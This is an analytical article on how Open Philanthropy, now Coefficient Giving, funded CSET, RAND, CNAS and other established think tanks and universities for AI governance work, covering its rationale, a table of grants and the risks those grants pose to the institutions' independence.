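# Open Philanthropy's funding of established think tanks and universities for AI governance

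## Why Open Philanthropy turned to established institutions

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker based in San Francisco, was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Since 2015 it has funded work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Part of that money goes to AI governance, the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI systems. Many of the recipients are young groups that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Others are universities and policy institutes with reputations independent of that movement. They include the RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown University, which houses the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank founded in 2019 with Open Philanthropy's money.

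### The funder

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were hedge fund employees who wanted to give to charity but could not find out where a dollar would help most, as Karnofsky recounts in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018). In 2007 they founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. A few years later they met Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a couple who had the same question and billions of dollars to give away. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

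Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. Together they had given away more than $4 billion by the time Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to mark its effort to attract other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion the organization directed in 2025.

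Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism. In a 2016 essay for the organization, Karnofsky wrote that many of its staff belonged to that community and had many friends in it. The movement's way of thinking also explains why Open Philanthropy funds work on AI. It picks causes that it judges important, neglected and tractable, and Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that neither governments nor companies have much incentive to worry about very unlikely, very bad outcomes. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive by 2036. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), recall that the estimate felt very bold at the time.

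### The case for buying advice

A think tank studies public policy and presents its findings to policymakers. Writing for Open Philanthropy in 2013, Karnofsky contrasted the Brookings Institution, which presents itself as a source of trusted centrist analysis, with think tanks that exist to promote particular ideas or coalitions. Officials rely on both kinds because they are short of time and specialists. A congressional office has a small staff covering many subjects, and agencies often encounter a new technology before they have hired anyone who understands it.

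This gives donors an opportunity. Karnofsky argued to Wiblin and Harris that relatively small sums have sometimes had a large effect on government decisions. He distinguished paying people to develop policy ideas from paying for elections, and thought slower, riskier spending often had more impact.

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy applied this general view to AI when it explained its founding grant to CSET. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* starts from the forecast that demands for government action would become more frequent if AI research kept up its pace. Such action, whether a large funding decision or a regulation, could do a great deal of good or harm, depending on details that nobody could yet foresee. A donor in that position can't usefully draft the rule in advance, but it can try to make sure that whoever drafts it later has good information.

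Open Philanthropy also considered the advice that officials would otherwise get. It thought national security circles were too focused on technological superiority, a point it took from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for CNAS. Being ahead of a rival does nothing to prevent accidents or to deal with what Danzig called emergent effects, which belong to a whole system rather than to any single part. His example was the First World War. For AI, the emergent effects Open Philanthropy had in mind were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, and it feared that a single-minded pursuit of superiority would make both more likely. It concluded that advising the government well was among the most promising ways to reduce the danger, and that CSET was the best opportunity to do so that it expected to see for some time.

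Most of this reasoning holds up. Demand for government action on AI did grow, and the details were unforeseeable in 2019. The diagnosis of the security establishment has weaker support because it rests mainly on one think-tank report. Danzig may well have been right, but Open Philanthropy cited the report as a reason to fund think-tank advice after paying for outreach about it, as it disclosed in a footnote.

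Open Philanthropy chose Georgetown, and people with government careers, for their credibility. Before making the grant, it asked leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking about CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the intelligence community's research agency, and concluded that they respected him. His founding team included a former CIA China analyst, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, and Helen Toner, who came from Open Philanthropy itself. Officials were more likely to listen to such people than to a new group of effective altruists with no record in Washington. Open Philanthropy also wanted "safety-conscious" advice, and it described Matheny as unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies. It was therefore paying for expertise with a known leaning, which it believed existing advisers lacked.

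### Sign uncertainty

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant and later ran the AI governance program, gave a second, more general reason in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). He did not know which policies to favor. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give the lead in AI to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics more cooperative through economic growth, or leave too little time to solve the safety problems. Even a successful campaign for goals like these might turn out to do harm. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about whether the effect is positive or negative.

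He gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of achieving nothing, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and the same 40% chance of doing 100 units of good, it is still twice as likely to help as to hurt, but its expected value drops to 20 units, or one for every $50,000.

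The same arithmetic shows why a funder in this position would rather pay for research than lobby for a rule. Suppose a proposed rule has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. A campaign certain to get it passed has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20. Suppose instead that the same money pays for researchers who can tell whether the rule is good or bad 80% of the time, and that officials adopt it only if the researchers approve. A good rule then passes with probability 0.6 × 0.8, which adds 48, and a bad one passes with probability 0.4 × 0.2, which subtracts 8. The total is 40, twice the value of the campaign. If the rule is as likely to be bad as good, the campaign has an expected value of zero, while the research is still worth 30. The institutions and trained people are also still there when the next rule comes up.

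The example also shows that research is better than lobbying only if people with power read it. If officials heed the researchers only a third of the time, and otherwise do nothing, the 40 units fall to about 13 and the lobbying campaign does better. This is a good reason to want the research to come from institutions that officials read, such as RAND or Georgetown.

Open Philanthropy remained willing to fund some advocacy. Muehlhauser listed research, training, career support and advice to governments, along with advocacy for the few goals he had come to believe in, such as better methods for gaining high assurance that advanced AI systems will work as intended. He had no concrete list of these goals because his expectations about their effects were still changing. He said few people in AI governance shared the funder's interest in transformative AI, and that it would pay for useful work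 whether or not the grantee shared it, which allowed it to fund established institutions. The grants he listed from 2015 and 2016, the earliest, went mostly to small organizations close to effective altruism, such as the Future of Life Institute and AI Impacts. By 2020 the list included MIT, Stanford, RAND, CNAS and the Wilson Center, a Washington institute that ran AI seminars for congressional staff.

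### Hits, and a precedent from 1991

None of this makes success likely, and Open Philanthropy never said it did. In the 2016 essay, Karnofsky explained its philosophy of "hits-based giving". On this view, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 premature deaths is worth the same as one with a 90% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A funder that reasons this way can accept many failures if one enormous success makes up for them. Karnofsky's examples were the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, the contraceptive pill and, most relevant here, the conservative donors who spent decades building a legal movement in the United States without being able to predict the result. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence before funding something, and he thought work aimed at influencing policy was hard to test in advance anyway. Nor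 would Open Philanthropy put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles.

Uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm limits how far this approach can go. A portfolio of bets can absorb many grants that do nothing but, as Muehlhauser pointed out, far fewer that do damage. The funder has since become a little more cautious in general. The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* concedes that the funder's estimates probably err toward optimism. It also counts among its disappointments the advocacy that the funder supported for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, most of which never secured the money it sought.

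Muehlhauser's model of a hit in technology policy was the Nunn-Lugar Act. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it held more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force, and Ash Carter and others wrote its report on what might happen to that arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for Carter and his colleagues to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter stayed behind with the senators' aides to draft legislation. The resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and his colleagues.

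Muehlhauser used the Nunn-Lugar example only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. He denied that AI resembles loose warheads or that arms control for AI was urgent. One of his footnotes quotes a recollection by Carter and William Perry that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived, so the foundations may have hastened the law more than caused it. Hardly anyone doubted that securing stray warheads was good, whereas on Muehlhauser's account it was often unclear whether an AI policy would do good or harm. The precedent supports the claim that a well-timed report can move Congress, but it is little help to a funder who doesn't know which policies Congress should adopt.

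### From doubt to definite aims

Open Philanthropy had anticipated some of this when it listed the risks of the CSET grant. One risk was that the grant was premature, since the benefits and dangers of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, and there might be no useful advice to give yet. Worse, CSET might draw attention to AI as a security matter and provoke early regulation, which the funder thought might well be harmful. It also expected a new organization to run into unforeseen problems.

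A hits-based funder can accept wasting money on advice that comes too early to be useful, but advice that leads to bad regulation does the kind of harm that halved the value of Muehlhauser's second grant. The funder's only response to this risk was its belief that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully. Funding an institution therefore doesn't remove the uncertainty about whether a grant will do good or harm, but only leaves the decision to people the funder trusts to handle it well.

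Over the next few years the doubt receded. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) recalled his earlier uncertainty, wrote that much had changed, and listed measures he now thought would help. They included licenses for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. Muehlhauser, who also sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, presented the measures as personal opinions and warned that any of them could prove harmful on closer analysis. His views were still unsettled. A year earlier he had weakly favored subsidies for American chipmaking and AI research, but now he weakly expected them to do net harm, and he added that more analysis could reverse his view again.

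By 2025 the organization had preferences of its own. Berger and Oehlsen, its two most senior executives, quoted the questions from the 2020 post to describe its early days. The work they found valuable included two bills, the bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in Congress and California's SB 53, which would both require large AI developers to adopt certain safety and security practices. It also included support for think tanks and university centers, which they described as "institutional homes" for people who study the safety and security of AI. They also said it was very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. This is a change in emphasis from 2019, though it doesn't contradict the 2019 complaint, which was about pursuing superiority single-mindedly.

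This partly undermines the original case. The argument from sign uncertainty was that a funder who can't tell good rules from bad should pay people to find out, and a funder who already favors particular bills has less reason to do that. The phrase "institutional homes" suggests that the think tank instead provides a place to work and a respected affiliation for researchers from a field the funder has done much to build. That may be worth paying for, but the 2020 calculation supported paying for research into which rules are good.

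The change would be easier to accept if Open Philanthropy had shown how it resolved Muehlhauser's worry that an American rule would push AI development toward less careful countries. Berger and Oehlsen give four reasons why the field looks different: AI has advanced quickly, more experts agree about the worst risks, experiments have begun to show models misbehaving, and governments now treat AI as a matter of national competition. The first three are reasons to think the danger is greater or nearer, but they don't resolve Muehlhauser's worry, and the fourth arguably makes it worse. Muehlhauser acknowledged that his 2023 post left out most of his reasoning.

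On the other hand, a funder that spends years paying for research ought to end up with opinions, or the research was a waste. The aims are also fairly modest. SB 53 mostly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which produces information that an uncertain funder should want. Berger and Oehlsen say that substantial uncertainty remains, that they are often skeptical of AI regulation, and that they fund people who disagree with them. As an example, they cite a RAND paper that found current language models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack, while researchers at another group they had funded found that such models could help novices develop pathogens. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that the organization still had no single theory of how to make AI go well.

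The other half of the 2019 case was that officials will face choices whose details nobody can predict and will need someone competent to ask. That argument holds whatever the funder has come to believe. Caleb Watney, a think-tank founder who took over its American AI policy grants in July 2026, makes nearly the same argument in Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), where he speaks of keeping "well-vetted ideas on the shelf". But in 2019 the funder had no policy to promote, so grantees had little reason to adjust their advice to suit it. Now that it favors particular bills, the value of the advice also depends on whether CSET, RAND and CNAS remain free to tell officials that those bills are a mistake.

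## The grants, their size and their terms

Between August 2017 and the middle of 2025, Open Philanthropy committed at least $163 million to established institutions for work on AI governance. More than 60% of it went to CSET, and CSET and RAND together received over 80%. The true total is somewhat higher because this figure omits some grants that Open Philanthropy had made to MIT and RAND by 2020. It also excludes separate grants to universities for technical AI research.

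| Recipient | Date | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years | Launch of the center |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not stated | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | 3 years | General support |
| Georgetown University | December 2021 | $246,564 | Not stated | AI and cybersecurity policy fellowship |
| Georgetown University | After December 2021 | $239,061 | Not stated | Same fellowship |
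| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Not stated | Discretionary gift: training program, research fund |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Not stated | Discretionary gift: the same, plus graduate school and China center |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2,500,000 | Not stated | Discretionary gift: training program, research fund |
| RAND | July 2024 | $5,000,000 | Not stated | Discretionary gift: several initiatives |
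| RAND | August 2024 | $6,000,000 | Not stated | Discretionary gift: Technology and Security Policy Center |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Not stated | Discretionary gift: same uses as October 2023 |
| CNAS | August 2017 | $260,000 | Not stated | Richard Danzig's report on technological risk |
| CNAS | September 2018 | $400,352 | Not stated | Danzig's outreach to officials |
| CNAS | October 2020 | $116,744 | Not stated | AI governance |
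| CNAS | 2020 or 2021 | $24,350 | Not stated | Planning grant |
| CNAS | September 2021 | $101,187 | 18 months | Working group on military AI |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 | 3 years | AI policy and governance |
| CNAS | June 2025 | $8,324,325 | 3 years | AI policy and governance |
| CSIS | September 2020 | $118,307 | Not stated | Planning grant |
| Stanford (CISAC) | September 2020 | $67,000 | Not stated | Planning grant |
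| Stanford (CISAC) | After September 2020 | $365,361 | Not stated | Scenarios for AI and strategic stability |
| Wilson Center | July 2018 | $400,000 | 2 years | AI policy seminars |
| Wilson Center | February 2020 | $368,440 | 2 years | AI policy seminars |
| Wilson Center | June 2020 | $496,540 | Not stated | More seminars |
| Wilson Center | April 2021 | $291,214 | Not stated | Pilot of a training program |
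| Wilson Center | January 2022 | $2,011,251 | 2 years | Training for congressional staff |
| Carnegie Endowment | March 2022 | $597,717 | 2 years | International AI governance |
| Carnegie Endowment | April 2025 | $443,732 | 2 years | International AI governance |
| University of Oxford | About 2025 | $5,423,018 | Not stated | AI Governance Initiative |
| MIT | 2025 | $3,600,000 | Not stated | AI trends and impacts |

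### CSET

Open Philanthropy said the founding grant was large compared with its other grants, partly because a new center needs a long commitment to get started. Two years later it added $8 million of general support, which a grantee may spend on any of its work. A further $38.92 million followed in August 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The three grants total $101.92 million.

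In 2019 Open Philanthropy warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He went to the White House in 2021, and Dewey Murdick, who had run CSET's data science work, replaced him. Open Philanthropy still renewed its funding. It presumably decided that the center could manage without its founder, but it doesn't discuss this in its short notice of the August grant.

Press accounts usually give the total as $97 million, which is the original $55 million plus a $42 million increase that CSET announced once Murdick was in charge. The increase doesn't match Open Philanthropy's figures, which are $38.92 million for August 2021 and $46.92 million for both of that year's grants. CSET may have counted part of the January money as new, though that is a guess. CSET also announced that its total funds for 2019 to 2025 exceeded $100 million, but it thanked the Hewlett Foundation,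 the Public Interest Technology University Network and Georgetown for their support, so that total may include their money. For Open Philanthropy's share, $101.92 million is the safest figure because it comes from the funder's record of each grant.

CSET says the commitment lasted until 2025, and Open Philanthropy isn't among the donors CSET thanked for gifts that year. In its annual report, CSET (2026) named two donors of $1 million or more, Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett, NobleReach and Smith Richardson foundations each gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Apple, Leidos and Forterra each gave less than $100,000. Nvidia and Danzig, who wrote *Technology Roulette*, each gave less than $15,000.

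The minimums of those ranges add up to only about $2.4 million. Open Philanthropy had been giving nearly $15 million a year on average. To replace that in 2025, Falls and Google.org would have had to give at least $10 million between them, even if every other donor gave the maximum in its range. This is possible, but CSET's *Funding Policy*, which seems to rank donors by their total giving over the years, lists only Open Philanthropy above $10 million. CSET may also have still been spending older grants in 2025, which a list of that year's gifts wouldn't include. It has also set up the CSET Forum, a group of paying supporters that companies can join.

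Georgetown received two further grants, of $246,564 and $239,061, which Open Philanthropy recommended for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy.

### RAND

Matheny became RAND's president in 2022, and the large gifts began the next spring. All six were discretionary, meaning RAND's president could allocate them as he saw fit. Matheny used the first $5.5 million to start a technology policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The largest gift, $10.5 million, also supported RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

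In April 2024 Open Philanthropy gave another $2.5 million for the training program and the research fund. In July it gave what it reported as $5 million to several initiatives. In August it gave $6 million, which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million, which brings the six gifts to $32 million. A further $10 million over three years for testing AI systems, reportedly awarded in September 2025, would bring the total to $42 million.

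RAND's work on testing also has other backers. RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, run a project called Canary. The Audacious Project, a joint funding initiative, raised about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That money shouldn't be added to Open Philanthropy's gifts.

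RAND's biosecurity money should not be counted as AI governance funding either, because it came from a different Open Philanthropy program. Politico reported in 2023 that it was $10 million, but Open Philanthropy gives the amount as $14 million. Open Philanthropy may have raised the sum later, as it did with a grant to CNAS. Matheny had discretion over this gift too.

CSET received $63 million while Matheny ran it, and RAND has received at least $32 million for AI work under him. Together, that is more than half of the $163 million, not counting biosecurity grants.

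### CNAS and the smaller recipients

In August 2017, before CSET existed, Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CNAS, giving it $260,000 so that Danzig could revise and publish the manuscript that became *Technology Roulette*, according to Good Ventures' *CNAS — Technological Risks and National Security*. A $400,352 grant the following year let Danzig continue presenting the report's ideas to officials, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*. Open Philanthropy therefore helped pay for the report as well as the outreach it disclosed when it made its case for CSET.

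Three small grants followed in 2020 and 2021. In one of them, Open Philanthropy gave $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on ways to prevent military AI from causing miscalculation between states. In July 2022 CNAS received a three-year grant that Open Philanthropy first listed at $4,816,710. The amount rose to $5,149,398 in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*, so totals from before and after that date differ by about $333,000. The renewal, which Good Ventures lists at $8,324,325, brings the total since 2018 to $14.1 million, or $14.4 million with the 2017 grant.

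CSIS, one of Washington's largest foreign policy institutes, has only one known AI grant, the $118,307 listed in Good Ventures' *Center for Strategic and International Studies — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition*. CSIS also hosted a fellow in 2022 under a technology policy fellowship on which Open Philanthropy spent $2,869,940. Some host organizations received part of that money, so the totals for individual institutions may be slightly low.

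The Wilson Center received about $3.6 million, most of it for teaching. Open Philanthropy began in 2018 with $400,000 for seminars, which it hoped would also help identify influential experts. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* records that, after a pilot costing $291,214, Open Philanthropy committed just over $2 million to train congressional staff and other policymakers. The Carnegie Endowment received about $1 million in two grants, both for research led by Matt Sheehan on international AI governance. Brookings seems to have received nothing for AI. Its one known grant, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Brookings Institution* entry, was $100,000 for work on China and India.

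Open Philanthropy also lists $5,423,018 for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and $3.6 million for MIT's research on AI trends and impacts. The MIT grant is a borderline case of AI governance funding, but it concerns the course and effects of AI more than how to build it.

### How a grant is made, and what the terms allow

Most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants came from its own research rather than applications, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders in the field. A staff member then investigated the proposal. Muehlhauser investigated the CSET proposal, and both he and CSET's staff reviewed the public explanation of the grant before publication.

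Open Philanthropy also invited institutions to submit proposals in six areas: technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Applicants began with an expression of interest. The *Request for Proposals* lists typical awards of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years in a later round, which closed in January 2026. Carnegie won its 2025 grant through this process, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*. The grant was about $222,000 a year, near the bottom of the later round's range.

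Approval has since become quicker. A typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides its main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A recent $10 million grant to help a mathematician set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation.

A grant's form matters as much as its size. A project grant commits the grantee to a subject. CNAS must spend its two large grants on AI policy and governance, which still leaves it a wide choice of work, while Carnegie's grants are for a particular project with a named leader. General support lets an institution change its plans without asking the funder. Murdick said that CSET's funding let researchers pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables." Open Philanthropy gave that freedom to CSET, a center it had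 created, but none of its known AI grants to older institutions was for general support.

Planning grants pay an institution to work out whether a larger project is worth doing. In September 2020, CSIS and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) each received one to explore AI accidents in the context of technological competition. CISAC later received $365,361 from Good Ventures to study hypothetical scenarios, while CSIS has no known follow-up grant. CNAS received a $24,350 planning grant from Open Philanthropy and later received millions of dollars. At about $210,000 in total, the three planning grants were a cheap way to test institutions with little record in the field.

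RAND's discretionary gifts are harder to classify. Formally, they let RAND's president, Matheny, decide how to spend the money. But he had already decided by the time Open Philanthropy published each gift, so it could list the uses. That makes the gifts closer to project grants than the word "discretionary" suggests, though Open Philanthropy didn't say how much went to each use or how long the money should last.

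### Long and short explanations

For the CSET grant, Open Philanthropy published its theory of why advice matters, biographies of the team, three goals and a list of risks. For the first RAND gift, it gave its reasons in one sentence, saying it had been impressed with Matheny's past work and thought RAND well placed to use the money. It repeated that sentence a year later, including a mistake in CSET's name. In May 2025 it described the uses of the latest gift in the same words as in October 2023, again calling the China center "new".

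Open Philanthropy had explained an earlier grant to RAND more fully. In 2014 Good Ventures gave RAND $103,000, about a hundredth of the October 2023 gift, for a report on marijuana legalization in Vermont. In *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*, Open Philanthropy considered what would happen without the grant. State law already required a report, but the state had found only $20,000, and the lead researcher thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. Open Philanthropy also complained that RAND's rates seemed fairly high and worried about giving too much to a small circle of researchers. These judgments are specific enough for a reader to dispute, unlike a statement that RAND is well placed.

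Open Philanthropy gave just as little reasoning for other large grants. Its August 2021 grant to CSET was larger than all six RAND gifts combined and came with no more explanation, and it wrote two sentences about the $8.3 million for CNAS. Open Philanthropy could fairly say that it had already made the case for Matheny in 2019, but it made that case for him as head of a new center devoted to technology and security. It never explained publicly what its money would add at RAND, a large, old institution with many other clients.

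### How the sums compare

Open Philanthropy has often given at least as much to groups from its own circle as to established institutions. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group with roots in effective altruism, received about $3.4 million in February 2025, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records another $2.8 million in June. GovAI therefore received at least $6.2 million that year, nearly all of it general support, not counting a further grant in May. By comparison, CNAS's $8.3 million covers three years. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank with similar roots to GovAI's, received $11.5 million in 2025, more than CNAS has ever received in one grant.

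Established institutions receive a small part of the funder's AI giving. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Those categories may not cover all of its policy grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated 2025 giving at about $400 million across 226 grants, based on public records, and cautioned that an unknown amount of giving was not public. The known 2025 grants to RAND, CNAS, Carnegie, Oxford and MIT total about $20 million, or 5% of that estimate. The reported grant to RAND for testing AI systems would raise the share to about 8%.

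The share has probably fallen further in 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion this year in the same three categories, and it committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is nearly as much as all the known grants to established institutions since 2017 combined. Muehlhauser helped recommend $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. But the policy program may be growing too, since Coefficient Giving was recruiting staff in Washington in the summer of 2026 to work on American AI policy.

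## What protects or threatens the institutions' independence

A grant that is small for Open Philanthropy can make up most of a research center's budget. The donor can benefit from that dependence without dictating conclusions, by choosing people who already agree with it or funding work on the subjects it worries about. A grantee that needs another grant may try not to annoy the donor, and a researcher may drop an awkward finding without being asked. CSET, RAND and CNAS face these pressures to very different degrees.

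### Choosing people

Open Philanthropy openly preferred people who shared its outlook. In explaining its founding grant to CSET, it wrote that Jason Matheny broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. It had also warned that it would reconsider its support if he left, so it was clear from the start that the center's funding depended partly on who led it.

Matheny joined the White House in March 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), so of that year's two grants only the August one tests the warning. CSET kept its funding after he left. That is weaker evidence of how Open Philanthropy would have treated a director it disagreed with, because his successor came from the founding team it had already praised. The test would have been stronger if Georgetown had appointed someone who thought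 the risk of catastrophe was exaggerated.

Open Philanthropy had supported RAND before Matheny arrived, so he wasn't the only reason to fund it. But the April 2023 gift, made after he arrived, was more than 50 times the size of the one for the Vermont marijuana report, and Open Philanthropy cited his record as a reason for it. Letting him allocate the gifts meant giving up formal control over individual projects, though a donor that has chosen the right person to allocate its money has little need for that control. The arrangement also shifts the pressure to please the donor from researchers to Matheny, since a RAND researcher who wants this money has to persuade him rather than Open Philanthropy.

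None of this implies that anyone is insincere. The Washington Examiner, in an otherwise critical article, concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Most of these researchers would probably hold the same views without the grants, but the grants change how often officials hear those views. Suppose Washington has ten AI analysts, two of whom put catastrophic risks first, and a donor pays for five more who think like those two. Officials would then hear that view from seven of fifteen analysts instead of two of ten, even though nobody had changed their mind.

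### Choosing subjects

RAND says in its answers to common questions that its research topics and questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests." This is normal for an organization that does research under contract, but it means that RAND is often independent only in how it answers a question someone else has chosen. For example, a team funded to study whether AI could help terrorists make a pathogen is free to conclude that it couldn't, but not to spend the year studying hiring algorithms instead.

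RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, rejected the idea that research on catastrophic AI risks crowds out work on more immediate problems. He told Politico that analysts can study those risks and other effects of AI at the same time (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023). That is plausible for RAND as a whole, which has hundreds of other funders, but less so for a small center with one main donor.

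CSET had more freedom than CNAS because much of its money was general support. Its spokesperson, Tessa Baker, told Politico that some of its researchers emphasized AI's real-world harms as well as long-term risks. One of CNAS's 2020 grants went specifically to the researcher Paul Scharre, who later advocated licenses for advanced AI. The grant may have influenced him, but a donor worried about advanced AI would have been drawn to someone like him anyway, so the timing is weak evidence that it did.

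Open Philanthropy has sometimes paid people to challenge it. Berger and Oehlsen recall that it held a contest for essays that would influence its views on AI risk, and gave the top prize to a Forecasting Research Institute paper that strongly disputed its thinking at the time. This is to its credit, though the contest was still about a subject the donor already prioritized.

### Needing the next grant

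CSET depended on Open Philanthropy for nearly all its funding in its early years. The founding grant alone provided $11 million a year, and in 2023 Politico still described CSET as "funded almost entirely" by Open Philanthropy.

Long grant terms reduced this dependence. CSET began with five years of money, and Open Philanthropy added more about halfway through. An analyst could publish something unwelcome in 2020 without putting the next year's salaries at risk. The pressure would have been greater toward the end of the commitment in 2025, when CSET needed either a renewal or new donors. RAND needed Open Philanthropy far less, but it received six gifts in about two years, so it was always close to another funding decision.

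The July 2022 grant to CNAS was about $1.7 million a year, and its 2025 successor is about $2.8 million a year. CNAS would need an annual income of $28 million for the current grant to be only a tenth of it. If each person costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the grant pays for about eleven people. Losing it might not threaten CNAS, but it could end much of its AI work.

RAND is much larger, with revenue of $555.7 million in the year to September 2025 and $510.7 million the year before, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Four of Open Philanthropy's AI gifts, totaling $24 million, fell in the earlier year and equaled 4.7% of revenue. The only gift on the funder's public list for the later year equaled less than 0.5% of revenue, or about 2% with the $10 million it reportedly awarded for testing AI systems. Biosecurity money creates the same dependence. Including it,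 Good Ventures paid RAND about $26.7 million in 2023, according to *The Rand Corporation*, an entry in Grantable's grant database. That is about 5% of a year's revenue. RAND would survive without these gifts. Its revenue was already $399 million in 2021, before they began, according to InfluenceWatch.

These percentages understate Open Philanthropy's importance because RAND can't spend most of its revenue as it likes. Federal agencies supplied 92% of its American contract and grant revenue in 2025, and each contract pays for a particular study, so RAND can't use an Army contract to keep an AI center open. It is fairer to compare the AI gifts with RAND's contributions, which were $32.7 million in the year to September 2024. If RAND recorded all four gifts as contributions in that year, Open Philanthropy supplied nearly three quarters of that year's contributions.

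The effect is stronger still inside a single center. The $6 million that went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center in 2024 was 1.2% of RAND's revenue for the year. But suppose, for illustration, that the center had 40 staff who cost $250,000 each. It would need $10 million a year, and the gift would cover 60% of that. Losing the money would barely affect RAND as a whole, but the center would have to find another donor or dismiss more than half its staff. The center's budget therefore matters more than RAND's to the analysts who write about AI.

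RAND's contributions nearly tripled the following year, to $96.7 million. Open Philanthropy's known gifts explain little of the increase. By September 2025, a single donor, whom RAND doesn't name, accounted for about 68% of the money donors had promised but not yet paid, or roughly $35 million, so RAND's philanthropic income remains concentrated. RAND's *How We're Funded* also lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety, and Effektiv Spenden, a German group that promotes effective giving, among its 2025 supporters. Having several donors protects RAND if one leaves, but it does less to encourage dissent if they share an outlook.

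### The biological-attack study

Self-censorship is much harder to measure because analysts who soften a sentence or shelve a project rarely tell anyone. Outsiders can only look for published findings that the donor might have disliked.

RAND published a paper finding that the language models of the day did not substantially increase the risk of biological attacks, though this was inconvenient for Open Philanthropy, which counts AI-assisted bioweapons among its greatest fears. Berger and Oehlsen contrast the RAND paper with another, which they note examined somewhat different conditions. They say that Open Philanthropy had funded the groups behind both papers, but not that it paid for the studies themselves.

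The case refutes the crudest version of the charge, that RAND can't publish anything its donor dislikes, but it proves little else. Suppose an independent institute and a timid one each publish ten studies, and each study has a 50% chance of reaching an unwelcome conclusion at the independent institute and a 25% chance at the timid one. An unwelcome study picked at random would be twice as likely to come from the independent institute. But the donor picked this example, and the chance of having at least one unwelcome study to pick from is 99.9% at the independent institute and 94% at the timid one. The example therefore hardly helps to tell the two apart.

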